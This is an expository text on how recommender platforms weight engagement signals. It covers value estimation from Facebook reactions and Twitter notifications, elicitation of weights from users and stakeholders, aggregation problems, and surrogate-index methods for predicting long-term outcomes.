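Milli and colleagues tried their formula on a dataset of about 70 million web links shared on Facebook. For each link, the dataset included the number of views and the number of each of six reactions (like, love, haha, wow, sorry and angry), broken down by age, gender and political leaning. Facebook had added enough random noise to protect privacy that some counts were negative, so Milli and colleagues used a regression method that allows for known noise to estimate how likely a viewer was to react in each way.

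They used the "love" reaction to stand for user benefit and counted it as one unit of value. They counted every other reaction in proportion to its correlation with love across the dataset, and also used this correlation as the reaction's value-faithfulness. To estimate the variance, they recalculated the reaction probabilities on 100 random resamples of 1,000 links and measured how much the probabilities varied.

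The test compared three sets of weights on links from 2017 that had at least 100,000 views in a month.

| Weights | How they were set | Reactions with the most weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User-optimal | Faithfulness divided by variance | Love and wow |
| Faithfulness only | Faithfulness | Love and like |
| Facebook's own | 1 for a like, 5 for any other reaction | The five emoji reactions, equally |

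For the first two, each month's data supplied the weights for ranking the next month's links. The user-optimal weights gave the highest total user value. The top-ranked links under these weights also contained less misinformation, as judged by Facebook's outside fact-checkers, and came from domains that experts rated more highly.

The comparison with faithfulness-only weights is the most informative about the theory. Total value was based on the same correlations as those weights, so without prediction error the faithfulness-only weights would have won almost by definition. They lost, which is good evidence that variance matters.

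The main weakness is that "love" reactions define value. A reader may be very glad to have seen a report on a flood or a corrupt official but is unlikely to react to it with a heart. If "love" is a poor guide to benefit, the user-optimal weights optimise the wrong thing more effectively. The results on misinformation and domain quality are stronger evidence of benefit because neither was part of the definition, but they measure accuracy and reputation, and a feed can do well on both without being worth a person's time.

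The correlations are also flawed because they use raw counts. A link that ten million people see will collect more love and more anger than one that few people see, so popularity alone can make "angry" look faithful. The calculation divides a correlation, which has no unit, by a variance measured in squared probabilities. Rare reactions have small variances on that scale, which may partly explain why "wow" did so well. The test reranked old links, so no user saw the new rankings and no publisher could respond to them.

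Milli and colleagues say that instead of using "love", a platform could survey users about whether they valued particular items, then compare how often they clicked, liked or shared the valued and unvalued ones. They regard strategy-robustness as the hardest property to measure because producers take time to adapt. They suggest asking producers what they do to get recommended.

### Working from one trusted signal

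The use of "love" simplified an earlier method. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, treat value as a hidden yes-or-no variable and use everything a user did with an item to estimate the probability that the user values it. This probability replaces the weighted sum. The designer has to name one *anchor*, an action whose relation to value is already known. For Twitter's recommended notifications, the researchers used pressing the "See less often" button as the anchor, assuming that nobody presses it on a notification they value.

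Suppose users press the button on 1% of the notifications they click, and on 4% of the clicked notifications that they don't value. Then a quarter of the clicked notifications must be unvalued, and a click implies a 75% chance of value. In general, for any set of actions $b$,

$$P(\text{valued} \mid b) = 1 - \frac{P(\text{button} \mid b)}{P(\text{button} \mid \text{not valued},\, b)}$$

The platform can count the top of the fraction but not the bottom, because it doesn't know which notifications are unvalued. The method handles this with a *Bayesian network*, a diagram whose arrows show which actions depend on which. In Twitter's network, pressing the button depends only on whether the user values the notification and how they reached it (by seeing it in the app's notifications tab, clicking it there or opening it from the phone's home screen). The 4% figure therefore applies to clicked notifications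 whether or not the user went on to retweet or reply.

To estimate that figure, the researchers compared notifications that Twitter had sent at random with ones its algorithm had chosen. They assumed that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. The method therefore needs assumptions like these as well as a trusted anchor, and Milli, Belli and Hardt describe this step as a rough heuristic. If the algorithm had been designed to maximize clicks, for instance, people might click more on the notifications it chose without valuing them more.

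They fitted the model to three days of data from millions of users. It started from a 50% chance of value and gave these estimates:

| Action | Chance that the user valued the notification |
| --- | --- |
| Clicked it in the app | 65% |
| Opened it from the home screen | 69% |
| Watched the video | 77% |
| Stayed on the tweet over 6 seconds | 80% |
| Replied | 93% |
| Favourited | 95% |
| Retweeted | 96% |
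| Stayed on the tweet over 20 seconds | 99% |
| Retweeted with a comment | 100% |

The model also captured combinations of signals that a plain weighted sum would miss. A long session in the app implied a 91% chance of value if the user had come in through the notification, but only 64% if the user was already in the app and clicked the notification there. Twitter could also refit the model as habits changed. For example, watching a video presumably became weaker evidence of value when videos began to play automatically.

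These estimates depend heavily on the arrows in the diagram. An earlier version had no arrows from clicking and opening to "See less often", and it put the chance of value after a click at 32%, which made clicking evidence against value. Users often opened notifications to find out what they were before rejecting them. A simpler model, which treated all the actions as independent once value was known, produced mostly negative probabilities.

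The researchers added the missing arrows after seeing implausible results, then judged the model by whether its results were plausible, so the plausible results only weakly confirm the model. They list stronger checks, such as whether the estimates predict users' survey answers, but they checked only the order of the actions.

The figures for replies and comments are a reason to want those checks. Replies can be angry, and Immorlica and colleagues describe offensive or sensational language as an easy way for creators to get retweets with comments. Yet in the model both actions count as near-proof of value. The choice of anchor probably explains this, since a user who is enjoying an argument or can't stop reading has little reason to press "See less often". The researchers rejected "favourite" as an anchor because people also use it to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation, and the same doubt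 applies to the "love" reaction in the Facebook test.

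## Weights asked of users and stakeholders

Hearts, favourites and replies are ambiguous evidence of benefit, so a service may prefer to ask people how much each measure should count. Designers can't safely guess the answers. In *Practitioners Versus Users*, Chen, Piao and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 users and 10 practitioners of recommenders on Chinese platforms for local services such as meals and travel. The two groups interpreted some values, including fairness, differently.

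### Importance ratings and swing weights

In a *direct importance rating*, the person scores each measure, say from 0 to 10, and the analyst divides each score by the total to get its weight. This method is quick, but the weights can't be interpreted until someone states the range of each measure.

Suppose a service compares versions of a feed by the share of posts that users call "worth my time" and the share that come from friends. A user rates "worth my time" as twice as important as friends' posts, so the analyst gives the measures weights of 2 and 1. The analyst also applies min-max scaling, which sets the worst available feed on each measure to 0 and the best to 1. Friends' posts range from 0% to 50% of a feed. The last two columns give the scores of two feeds under different ranges for "worth my time".

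| | "Worth my time" | From friends | Score if "worth my time" runs from 30% to 60% | Score if it runs from 10% to 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feed P | 55% | 10% | 1.87 | 1.33 |
| Feed Q | 45% | 35% | 1.70 | 1.58 |

P wins with the narrow range and Q wins with the wide one, although the user's answer and the two feeds are the same. The range widened only because the service added some much worse and much better feeds to its list. One percentage point of "worth my time" offsets 3.3 points of friends' posts with the narrow range, but only 1.25 with the wide one.

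*Swing weighting*, a method from decision analysis, puts the ranges into the question. The analyst describes a feed at the bottom of every range and asks which single measure the person would most like to move to the top. That move gets 100 points, and the person scores every other move relative to it. Dividing by the size of the range gives the weight per unit:

$$w_j = \frac{\text{points}_j}{\text{best}_j - \text{worst}_j}$$

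Suppose the user gives 100 points to raising "worth my time" from 30% to 60%, and 40 points to raising friends' posts from 0% to 50%. The weights are 3.33 and 0.8 per percentage point, so one percentage point of "worth my time" offsets about four of friends' posts. If "worth my time" could instead run from 10% to 90%, the same user should cut the 40 to 15 to keep that exchange rate, because the 100 points would now cover a much bigger improvement. But someone who just feels that friends' posts matter a bit less than half as much may answer 40 whatever the ranges are, and swing weighting would then be no better than a plain rating.

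### Weights estimated from choices

Other methods never ask for a number. In a *pairwise comparison*, the person sees two options with different values on the same measures and picks one. After a few dozen choices, the analyst looks for the weights that best explain them. A common model assumes that people judge each option by a weighted sum plus a random error. If the errors are normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, then

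$$P(\text{A chosen over B}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sum_j w_j (a_j - b_j)}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $a_j$ and $b_j$ are the two options' values on measure $j$. Suppose one feed has 10 points more of "worth my time", the other has 40 points more of friends' posts, and a user picks each equally often. That user's exchange rate is 1 to 4. The options show actual amounts, so the user doesn't have to guess at a range.

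Economists who run *discrete-choice* surveys show people only a few differences at a time, because nobody could compare two options on a hundred measures at once. They vary the differences at random and pool many people's answers. *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2014) used this method with about 4,600 Americans to weight 136 aspects of well-being, as a step towards an index that governments could track.

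Respondents imagined a personal decision between two options that would differ in a few ways over the next four years. One option might leave their health "much higher", for example, and the other their family's happiness. They answered on a six-point scale from "much prefer Option 1" to "much prefer Option 2". A regression then estimated the weights:

$$\text{preference} = \alpha + \sum_j \beta_j d_j + \varepsilon$$

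Here $d_j$ is the difference between the options on aspect $j$, coded from −1 to 1, and $\beta_j$ is the aspect's weight. A weight of 0.46 means moving an aspect from "much higher" in one option to "much higher" in the other shifts the answer by 46% of the scale.

| Aspect | Rank | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall well-being of you and your family | 1 | 0.46 |
| Being a good, moral person and living by your values | 4 | 0.40 |
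| Having a life with meaning and value | 10 | 0.32 |
| Feeling that what you do is worthwhile | 20 | 0.28 |
| Freedom from stress | 45 | 0.25 |
| Not feeling anxious | 92 | 0.13 |

Britain's statistics office asks people how worthwhile they find what they do and how anxious they felt the day before. An index that weighted those two answers equally would give anxiety about twice as much weight, relative to worthwhileness, as these respondents did.

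Social status and power over other people came last. Benjamin and colleagues suspect that people answered with the preferences they would like to have. That would be a serious fault in a forecast of behaviour, but it matters less for user benefit, which is judged on reflection.

The verbal scale brings back the problem of ranges, because respondents may have taken "much higher" to mean a bigger change for one aspect than for another. Benjamin and colleagues would ideally have given each aspect its own units, but they used words to keep the survey simple.

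In some questions, respondents voted on a national policy that would affect everyone. Across the 108 aspects that appeared in both forms, the personal and policy weights correlated at 0.81. But freedom to choose rose from 9th in the personal ranking to 1st in the policy ranking, and freedom from emotional abuse rose from 68th to 16th. A platform should therefore expect people to give different answers about their own feeds than about everyone's.

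### How a food charity's stakeholders set its weights

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) let the people affected by an algorithm choose its weights. The algorithm was for 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as shelters and food pantries. Staff had been matching donations to recipients by hand, often based on convenience, and 20% of the recipients got 70% of the donations. Sending more food to the neediest places could mean longer drives, so someone had to decide how much weight to give distance relative to need.

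The 23 participants came from the charity's staff, recipients, volunteers and donors. Each compared 40 to 50 random pairs of possible recipients on factors such as travel time, poverty rate and weeks since the last donation. A program then fitted each person's weights using the kind of choice model described above. Some participants also chose to write their own scoring rules, which gave points for each level of each factor. Of the 15 people who had both a fitted model and their own rule, 10 said the fitted model better represented their beliefs and 5 chose their own rule.

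The two methods could give different weights for the same person. One staff member put travel time first when comparing pairs, because the questions felt like the daily job, but favoured income and poverty when writing a rule. This person chose the fitted model because it seemed closer to what mattered in practice. A recipient's representative chose the hand-written rule, even though it agreed with 76% of new choices and the fitted model agreed with 90%, because they believed that policy should follow from principles, not case-by-case decisions. Accuracy can't settle which method to trust, because the test assumes that a person's choices are the right standard.

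Lee and colleagues combined all 23 models by a vote and ran the result on records of 1,760 past donations.

| | Staff decisions | Combined models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median donations per recipient organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Inequality of donations (Gini index, 0 = equal) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate where donations went | 18.3% | 21.6% |

The simulation found no loss of efficiency, which the charity had feared. It couldn't show whether volunteers would have accepted the drives.

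### Sliders on people's own feeds

Users can set the weights themselves with sliders and watch the feed change. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, a language model scored each post from 0 to 6 on 19 values such as tradition, caring and achievement. Participants set a weight from −1 to 1 for each value, and a post's overall score was the weighted sum of its 19 value scores.

The researchers then showed 250 participants two unlabelled versions of their own X feed and asked which one used their weights. People who had moved one slider were right 72.6% of the time, and people who had moved several were right 61.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among those who could move all 19 sliders, the settings had an average correlation of 0.39 with their answers to a values questionnaire. The weights therefore changed the feed noticeably and were somewhat related to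 what people cared about. But recognising a feed doesn't show that people prefer it or are better off with it.

The weight people give a value also depends on which other values they can choose. In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) gave 257 X users sliders for either a single published list of values or a library of 78. The average weight on "Equality" was 0.50 among people with a single list and 0.07 among people with the full library. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that people with more choice moved to specific values such as compassion or tolerance. If so, a platform that copied the 0.50 into a longer list would count the same concern several times.

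Some sliders set an exchange rate, while others set a strict order. *PILOT* (2025) describes the first kind. A user can put a weight of +2 on posts that mention a topic, and those posts move up without pushing out everything else. *Understanding Decentralized Social Feed Curation on Mastodon* (2025) describes sliders that run from "None" to "High Priority" for three sources of posts. The software places posts from a higher-priority source above those from a lower one, however old they are. Users of these sliders may not realise that they are choosing a strict order.

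People can also leave out things that matter to them. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 400 people described a feed they wanted on the social network Bluesky. An AI system then interviewed some of them, asking about the feed's purpose and raising cases they hadn't thought of. Of these, 48% preferred the feed built from the interview, 29% the one built from their first description, and 23% were neutral. The others revised their descriptions by hand with similar instructions, and their preferences split almost evenly, so the improvement seems to have come from the questioning.

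### Combining different people's weights

Personal feeds can use separate weights for each person, but a default feed or a charity's matching rule needs a single set for everyone. The simplest way to get one is to average the individual weights.

Suppose Ana sets her politics slider to 1, Ben sets his to −1, and both set humour to 0.2. The average weights are then 0 for politics and 0.2 for humour.

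| Post | Politics | Humour | Ana's score | Ben's score | Score at average weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Campaign speech | 6 | 0 | 6.0 | −6.0 | 0.0 |
| Political sketch | 3 | 3 | 3.6 | −2.4 | 0.6 |
| Cat video | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The sketch ranks first under the average weights, but Ana would rather see the speech and Ben would rather see the cat. Their weights on politics average to 0, as if neither cared about it, when both care about it more than anything else. Some of the averages in *Alexandria* may hide this kind of disagreement. Only 23 of the 78 values had an average weight clearly different from zero, yet nearly a third of the people with the full library had set even the least popular value. But that group had only 44 people, so some real preferences would have been too small to detect.

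Now suppose nine people share Ana's weights and one shares Ben's. The average weight on politics is 0.8, which puts the posts in exactly Ana's order, so Ben's weights change the average but not the ranking. Because the same average weights rank every post, this can happen every time, and a tenth of the users may never see the posts they prefer in the top places.

Voting doesn't solve this. *WeBuildAI* used the *Borda rule*, in which each person's model ranks all the options. With three options, the first gets 2 points, the second 1 and the third 0. Nine people like Ana and one like Ben would give the speech 18 points, the sketch 10 and the cat 2. With only Ana and Ben, all three posts would tie at 2. Strength of feeling doesn't affect the points, so nobody gains by pushing every slider to its maximum, but a person with far more at stake than the others gets no extra say.

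Participants in *WeBuildAI* also decided how many votes each group should have. On average they gave 46% to the charity's staff, 24% to recipients, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. The staff got the most mainly because they knew the whole operation. Each group split its votes equally among its members, so each of the three staff members had about 15% of all votes and each of the eight recipients had 3%. One volunteer noticed that the staff gave little weight to poverty and food access, and trusted the charity less afterwards but still called the algorithm fair.

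A service that wants to protect minorities can reserve places for them, for instance by ranking one post in ten with Ben's weights. Averaging does the least harm where people already agree. In Benjamin and colleagues' survey, the personal weights of different groups, such as men and women or liberals and conservatives, correlated at 0.86 or more. On policy, the weights of liberals and conservatives correlated at only 0.60. Liberals ranked the condition of animals, nature and the environment 1st, and conservatives ranked it 113th.

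### Problems with the answers

Small changes in wording can change the answers. Several participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe had found significant differences between asking whether a post made the user angry and asking whether it would make people angry. This lets companies pick the question that suits them. Some platforms had tested wordings to find ones that matched their existing quality measures, and former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose "good for the world" for that reason. Testing several wordings and publishing the results for all of them would make it harder for companies to choose a question for the answers it produces.

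If only the ratios between weights matter, the format of the questions seems to matter less than their wording. When Benjamin and colleagues raised the number of aspects per question from two to six, the personal weights roughly halved in size but kept a similar pattern, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.92 between formats. Careless answers changed the pattern more. The weights of people who rushed through the survey in under eight minutes correlated at no more than 0.32 with those of slower respondents, so the main results exclude the people who rushed.

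People may also answer strategically. Suppose one voter ranks three options a, b, c and another ranks them b, c, a. Under the Borda rule, b wins with 3 points, against 2 for a and 1 for c. If the first voter falsely ranks b last, all three tie at 2 and a has a chance of winning. On social media, people report or block posts to push them down in other users' feeds. Some platforms therefore cap the effect of such signals or score how much they trust each user. Personal sliders remove most of the motive to answer falsely, because a false setting worsens only that user's own feed.

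Most people don't use the controls they have. On most of the platforms at the workshop, fewer than 10% of users adjusted their ranking other than by following accounts. Participants in the slider trials were paid to use the sliders, so the trials can't show whether better controls would change this. Defaults matter a great deal. An internal Meta document reported that 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on, whereas 35% left them hidden when hiding was the default. One platform increased the use of controls up to tenfold with measures such as prompts and more visible buttons.

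A service can also learn from the few people who use a control and apply what it learns to everyone. Facebook found in 2022 that people gave negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. It trained a model to predict dislikes and used the predictions in ranking. Answers to the "worth your time" question improved by 3.3%, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8% to 10%.

The people who answer may differ from those who don't. The food charity recruited participants by email, and all but one were white. The people who eat the food didn't take part, so staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them. Thumbs-up ratings in a chat assistant such as ChatGPT also come only from users who choose to give them.

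Surveying a random sample helps, but many people ignore surveys, so analysts give more weight to answers from groups that seldom respond. Suppose a service surveys equal numbers of heavy and light users, and 8% of the heavy users and 2% of the light users reply. If 70% of the heavy users' answers and 40% of the light users' answers are favourable, 64% of all answers are favourable. Counting each light user's answer four times corrects the figure to 55%. This correction works only if the light users who replied resemble those who didn't.

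Finally, people state weights for small changes, and a service may apply them to large ones. Suppose a user's benefit is $\sqrt{f} + \sqrt{n}$, where $f$ is the number of posts from friends and $n$ the number of news posts seen each day. At 16 of each, one more post from a friend is worth the same as one more news post, so the user states equal weights. Changing the feed to 4 posts from friends and 30 news posts raises the weighted sum from 32 to 34, but lowers the user's benefit from 8 to about 7.5.

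Benjamin and colleagues show that if people prefer a balance to extremes, a fall in the weighted sum always means the person is worse off, however large the change, but a rise after a large change may leave them better or worse off. Designers can therefore use stated weights to reject a large change, but need to ask again before approving one. In the example, a user with 4 friends' posts and 30 news posts would value one more post from a friend at about 2.7 news posts.

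### Ranking by predicted survey answers

An item survey avoids some of these difficulties because it asks people to judge one item and leaves the weights to a statistical model. But one platform reported a correlation of 0.2 between its predictions and the answers, which means the predictions account for only 4% of the variation. Such predictions can still improve the ranking in a feed that picks from thousands of items, although they will often be wrong about a particular one. If both predictions and answers follow a normal distribution, the 1% of items with the highest predictions would get answers about half a standard deviation above average.

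In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predictions of how users would answer a "worth your time" question to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. But several platforms warned the workshop that the same prediction model performed differently across users, or across subjects such as cats and politics. A model that learns mostly from the majority's answers could therefore serve a minority badly, even when each user's feed has its own ranking.

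Meta trains such a model for Facebook Reels, its short videos. Each day, a random sample of viewers rate how well a video matches their interests, from 1 to 5. Engineers correct the ratings for sampling and nonresponse, convert them to yes or no, and train a small model to predict them. The small model's inputs include the main ranking model's existing predictions of what the viewer will do, so the survey answers help determine how much each kind of predicted engagement counts as a sign of interest.

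| | Meta's earlier rules | Survey-trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy (share of all verdicts that are right) | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision (share of predicted matches that are real) | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall (share of real matches found) | 45.4% | 66.1% |

The new model is clearly better, but more than a third of the videos it marks as matches are not matches, and it misses about a third of the real ones. Its predictions still need a weight in the ranking formula, and Meta says only that they give a modest boost to videos with high predicted interest.

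The rise in high survey ratings in Meta's A/B test is weak evidence of benefit if the ratings came from the same question the model had learned to predict. The gains in engagement and retention depend less on the survey.

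## Weights learned from records of a long-term outcome

A survey answer shows what a user thought of one video soon after watching it. Companies often care more about a *long-term target*, such as how much a person uses the service six months later, but most of their tests end too early to observe it. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, who said a typical test lasts between three days and three months. However, companies have records of what people who joined long ago did early on and what happened later, and analysts can fit the weights to those records.

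### How the surrogate index works

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, give the standard account of this method, which they first circulated in 2019. It combines two datasets, neither of which is complete:

| | Which version each person got | Short-term measures | Long-term target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experiment | Yes | Yes | No |
| Records | No | Yes | Yes |

The analyst first regresses the target on the measures in the records. The fitted equation then gives a predicted target for each person in the experiment, and this prediction is the *surrogate index*. Finally, the analyst subtracts the control group's average index from the treatment group's. If the regression is linear, the answer is the same as multiplying each weight by the change's effect on that measure and adding up:

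$$\text{predicted effect} = \sum_j w_j\,\Delta_j$$

Suppose a video app's target is the number of days a week that people use it six months later. In the records, each extra minute of daily viewing is associated with 0.02 more days, and each extra daily "save" (bookmarking a video for later) with 0.3 more. In an index with these weights, one save is therefore worth 15 minutes of viewing. The app tests a feature that starts the next video automatically. The feature adds 5 minutes of viewing a day and removes 0.2 saves, so the index predicts a gain of 5 × 0.02 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.04 days a week.

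Athey and colleagues recommend the method because it bases each measure's weight on how well the measure predicts the target, rather than on a subjective view of its importance. Somebody still has to choose the target, and the weights will serve users only as well as the target does.

### The three assumptions

Now suppose the new feature plays videos with the sound on, which embarrasses people in public. Neither minutes nor saves reflect this, but it reduces use by 0.06 days a week. The true effect is 0.04 − 0.06 = −0.02 days a week, and the team would launch a feature that makes people use the app less.

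Three assumptions together rule out such errors. In the formulas below, $T$ is 1 for people who got the new version and 0 for the others, $m$ stands for the measures, $Y$ for the target, and $X$ for facts from before the test, such as a person's age. $D$ is the dataset a person is in. $\perp$ means "is statistically independent of", and the vertical bar means "given".

*Unconfounded treatment* means that, among people with the same $X$, the version a person gets is unrelated to how they would respond to either version. Random assignment guarantees this.

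$$T \perp \big(Y(0),\,Y(1),\,m(0),\,m(1)\big)\;\big|\;X,\ D=\text{experiment}$$

Here $Y(1)$ is the value the target would take under the new version, and $Y(0)$ is the value it would take under the old one. The same notation applies to the measures.

*Surrogacy* means that, given a person's measures and $X$, which version they got gives no further information about the target. The change must affect the target only through the measures, so the embarrassing sound violates this assumption.

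$$T \perp Y\;\big|\;m,\ X,\ D=\text{experiment}$$

*Comparability* means that the same measures predict the same target in both datasets. The records must also cover the full range of values that the measures take in the experiment.

$$D \perp Y\;\big|\;m,\ X$$

With these assumptions, the records can fill in the column that the experiment lacks:

$$E[Y\mid m,T,X,\text{experiment}] = E[Y\mid m,X,\text{experiment}] = E[Y\mid m,X,\text{records}]$$

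The first step uses surrogacy and the second uses comparability. The last term is the surrogate index. Because users were randomly assigned to get the new version or not, the difference in the average index between the two groups equals the new version's average effect on the target.

The two datasets aren't enough to test whether the assumptions hold. Checking surrogacy would require records of the version and the target for the same people, and neither dataset has both.

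Athey and colleagues also work out how large the error is when surrogacy fails but the other assumptions hold. If the test gives the new version to a random share $p$ of users, then

$$\text{true effect} - \text{predicted effect} = E\!\left[\delta\,\frac{q(1-q)}{p(1-p)}\right]$$

where $\delta$ is the difference in expected target between people who have the same measures but got different versions, and $q$ is the chance that someone with those measures got the new version. A single change to an app usually shifts a measure only slightly compared with how much it varies between people. The measures then say little about who got which version, so $q$ is close to $p$ and the fraction is close to 1. The index misses almost all of the direct effect.

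If comparability fails, the weights may be wrong for the people in the test. For example, if a save is worth only 0.1 days to them, the prediction for the silent version of the feature should be 0.08 instead of 0.04. One workshop participant described how a company can cause this failure itself. Engagement on day 7 may have predicted engagement on day 60 in past tests, but if a team starts sending notifications every seven days, day-7 engagement will rise and no longer predict day-60 engagement in the same way.

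Using several measures makes surrogacy more plausible. Athey and colleagues describe an index fitted to informative advertisements, where clicks often lead to purchases. A clickbait advertisement would raise clicks without raising purchases, so an index based on clicks alone would be misleading. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website would probably reduce the error, since people who clicked by mistake tend to leave.

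### The California job-training test

To test the method, Athey and colleagues used a trial whose long-term result they already knew. In the late 1980s, a programme called GAIN helped welfare recipients in California find work. In Riverside County, researchers assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group, and followed them for 36 quarters (nine years). The programme raised the average employment rate over that time by 6.4 percentage points.

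Athey and colleagues set aside Riverside's long-term results and tried to predict them from the first few quarters of employment, earnings and welfare payments. The records came from 13,725 people in three other parts of the state. For comparison, they calculated a naive estimate by assuming that the average effect so far would last.

| Quarters of data | Naive estimate (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
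| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

With six quarters of data, the index came very close to the true 6.4, while the naive estimate was almost twice as high because the programme's early gains faded. The index's standard errors were also 35% lower than those from waiting nine years. An index can be more precise than the real outcome because it leaves out changes in people's later lives that are unrelated to the measures.

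With the full data, Athey and colleagues could test the assumptions. Among people with the same measures over one quarter, being in the programme still predicted an extra 5.2 points of employment, so surrogacy clearly failed. With six quarters of measures, the difference fell to 0.4 points, indistinguishable from zero. Comparability did fail at six quarters, as employment was 1.1 points lower in Riverside than among people elsewhere with the same measures. A constant gap cancels out because it affects the treatment and control groups equally, but different weights in the two places would not, and Athey and colleagues did not test for them here.

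The result depends heavily on the surrogacy assumption. Without it, six quarters of data are consistent with any effect between −18.6 and +12.4 points, so they don't show whether the programme helped.

Choosing six quarters was also easier because the long-term result was already known. An analyst who stopped after three would have reported 4.2 points, about a third too low, and would have had no way of knowing. Athey and colleagues therefore propose building a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies. The prediction was easier too, because the 36-quarter average included the six early quarters used to predict it.

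### Nine development trials

*Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) describes a broader test on nine trials in poorer countries. The trials lasted between 5 and 20 years and covered programmes including cash transfers, deworming pills and psychotherapy. For each trial, Bernard and colleagues hid the later results and predicted them from earlier survey rounds. The records came from the trial's own control group, which should have made comparability easy to satisfy.

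The index still underestimated the effects, on average by roughly half to two-thirds. The average error was between −0.05 and −0.07 standard deviations, depending on the statistical method, while the average true effect was 0.105. The index's standard errors were about half the size of the trials' own (52% for the method studied most closely), so an analyst could easily have been confident in a figure that was far too low.

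Bernard and colleagues suggest two reasons for the bias. The surveys probably missed some of the ways the programmes helped, such as by improving social and emotional skills, and the fitted equations pulled predictions towards the average, especially for people who did unusually well or badly. The first reason seems more convincing, because even a perfect index varies less than the real outcome, and ordinary regression, which doesn't shrink its weights, was about as biased as the machine-learning methods.

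The correlation between predicted and actual outcomes ranged from 0.02 to 0.92, and it had no clear relationship with how well the index estimated a programme's effect. A measure can predict who will do well even if the programme doesn't change it. Accurate forecasts of users' behaviour therefore don't show that a platform's weights are good.

Bernard and colleagues say researchers could treat the index as a reasonable lower bound. That makes sense for programmes whose unmeasured effects are likely to be good, but not for a feature with a hidden harm, as in the autoplay example, where the index was too high.

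### When the index gets the sign wrong

The autoplay feature is an example of the *surrogate paradox*. *Criteria for surrogate end points* (Chen, Geng and Jia, 2007) gave this name to cases where a treatment improves a measure, and the measure improves the outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a medical example. Patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die of heart problems, and regulators approved a drug that reduced the irregular beats. Later trials found that the drug increased the risk of cardiac death.

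The paradox can arise in three ways, based on questions that *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists from VanderWeele's *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates* (2013). The treatment may have a harmful direct effect, as the sound did. Some other factor may explain why the measure and the outcome go together. Or the treatment may change the measure in one group of people while the measure affects the outcome in another.

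The last possibility can mislead a company even if its average weights are correct. Suppose that for half of an app's users, each extra minute of viewing leads to 0.05 more days of use a week, and for the other half it makes no difference. The average weight is 0.025. A change to the app cuts viewing by 2 minutes per user in the first half and raises it by 10 minutes per user in the second. Average viewing rises by 4 minutes, so the index predicts a gain of 0.1 days. In fact, users in the first half lose 0.1 days and those in the second half see no change, so average use falls by 0.05 days.

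It is uncertain how often this happens on platforms. Most of the experts at the workshop thought that an effect seldom changes sign between the short and the long run, and Sigerson and colleagues cite a Microsoft report that found no experiment in which a significant effect had reversed. They add that there is little systematic public evidence, because long tests are expensive and companies reserve them for their biggest changes.

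The exceptions matter for user benefit, though, because they include changes to content quality. Facebook removed some quality terms, including its penalties for clickbait, from the ranking formula for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. An index fitted mainly to early activity would have favoured removing those terms.

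### Why logs mislead

On platforms, the most common problem with fitted weights is that active users score high on every measure. People with plenty of free time watch, save and comment more, and they are still using the platform six months later. A regression on the logs therefore overstates how much watching and saving contribute to retention.

Suppose half of an app's users are busy. They watch 10 minutes a day and will use the app two days a week in six months. The other half have more free time, watch 60 minutes a day and will use it five days a week. In a regression, 50 more minutes a day go with three more days a week, so each minute gets a weight of 0.06. But if free time explains the whole difference, a feature that adds 5 minutes a day won't increase later use, even though the predicted gain is 0.3 days a week.

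This violates surrogacy even though the feature has no direct effect on the long-term outcome. In the records, a busy person who watches 15 minutes because of the feature looks like someone with slightly more free time, so the analyst wrongly predicts that they will have the same long-term outcome as that person. The analyst can compare people with similar past activity, but no log contains everything that makes a person active.

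Confounding can distort the ratios between the weights, because there is no reason to expect it to inflate every weight by the same factor. The inflation is largest for whichever measure best identifies active people, so the weight on viewing time could rise a lot and the weight on saves only a little.

Companies can add to the problem by treating active users differently later. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) points out that if people with good early results later receive further investment, such as discounts, the index attributes the benefits of that investment to the early measures and so overstates the effect of a new treatment.

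Estimates from logs can be badly wrong, as an experiment at the music service Pandora shows. Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, varied the number of advertisements that almost 35 million listeners heard over 21 months. They then used several standard methods to try to estimate the effect of the advertisements from the logs of the 18 million listeners in the control group.

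| Basis of the estimate | Change in listening hours per extra ad per hour |
| --- | --- |
| Experiment | −2.1% |
| Logs, simple regression | −3.5% |
| Logs, adjusting for earlier listening, age and postcode | −6.3% |
| Logs, using differences in advertisers' demand across ages and regions | −11.5% |

The more elaborate methods did worse. One likely cause is that advertisers limit how often one person can hear the same advertisement. People who listen for many hours reach those limits and then hear fewer ads per hour, so heavy listening reduces advertising, and advertising also reduces listening. In the logs, more advertising even appeared to reduce paid subscriptions, but in the experiment each extra ad per hour raised the share of subscribers by 0.14 percentage points.

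No simple correction would have fixed these estimates, because the simple regression overstated the effect on hours but understated the effect on the number of days people listened (−1.1% instead of −1.9%).

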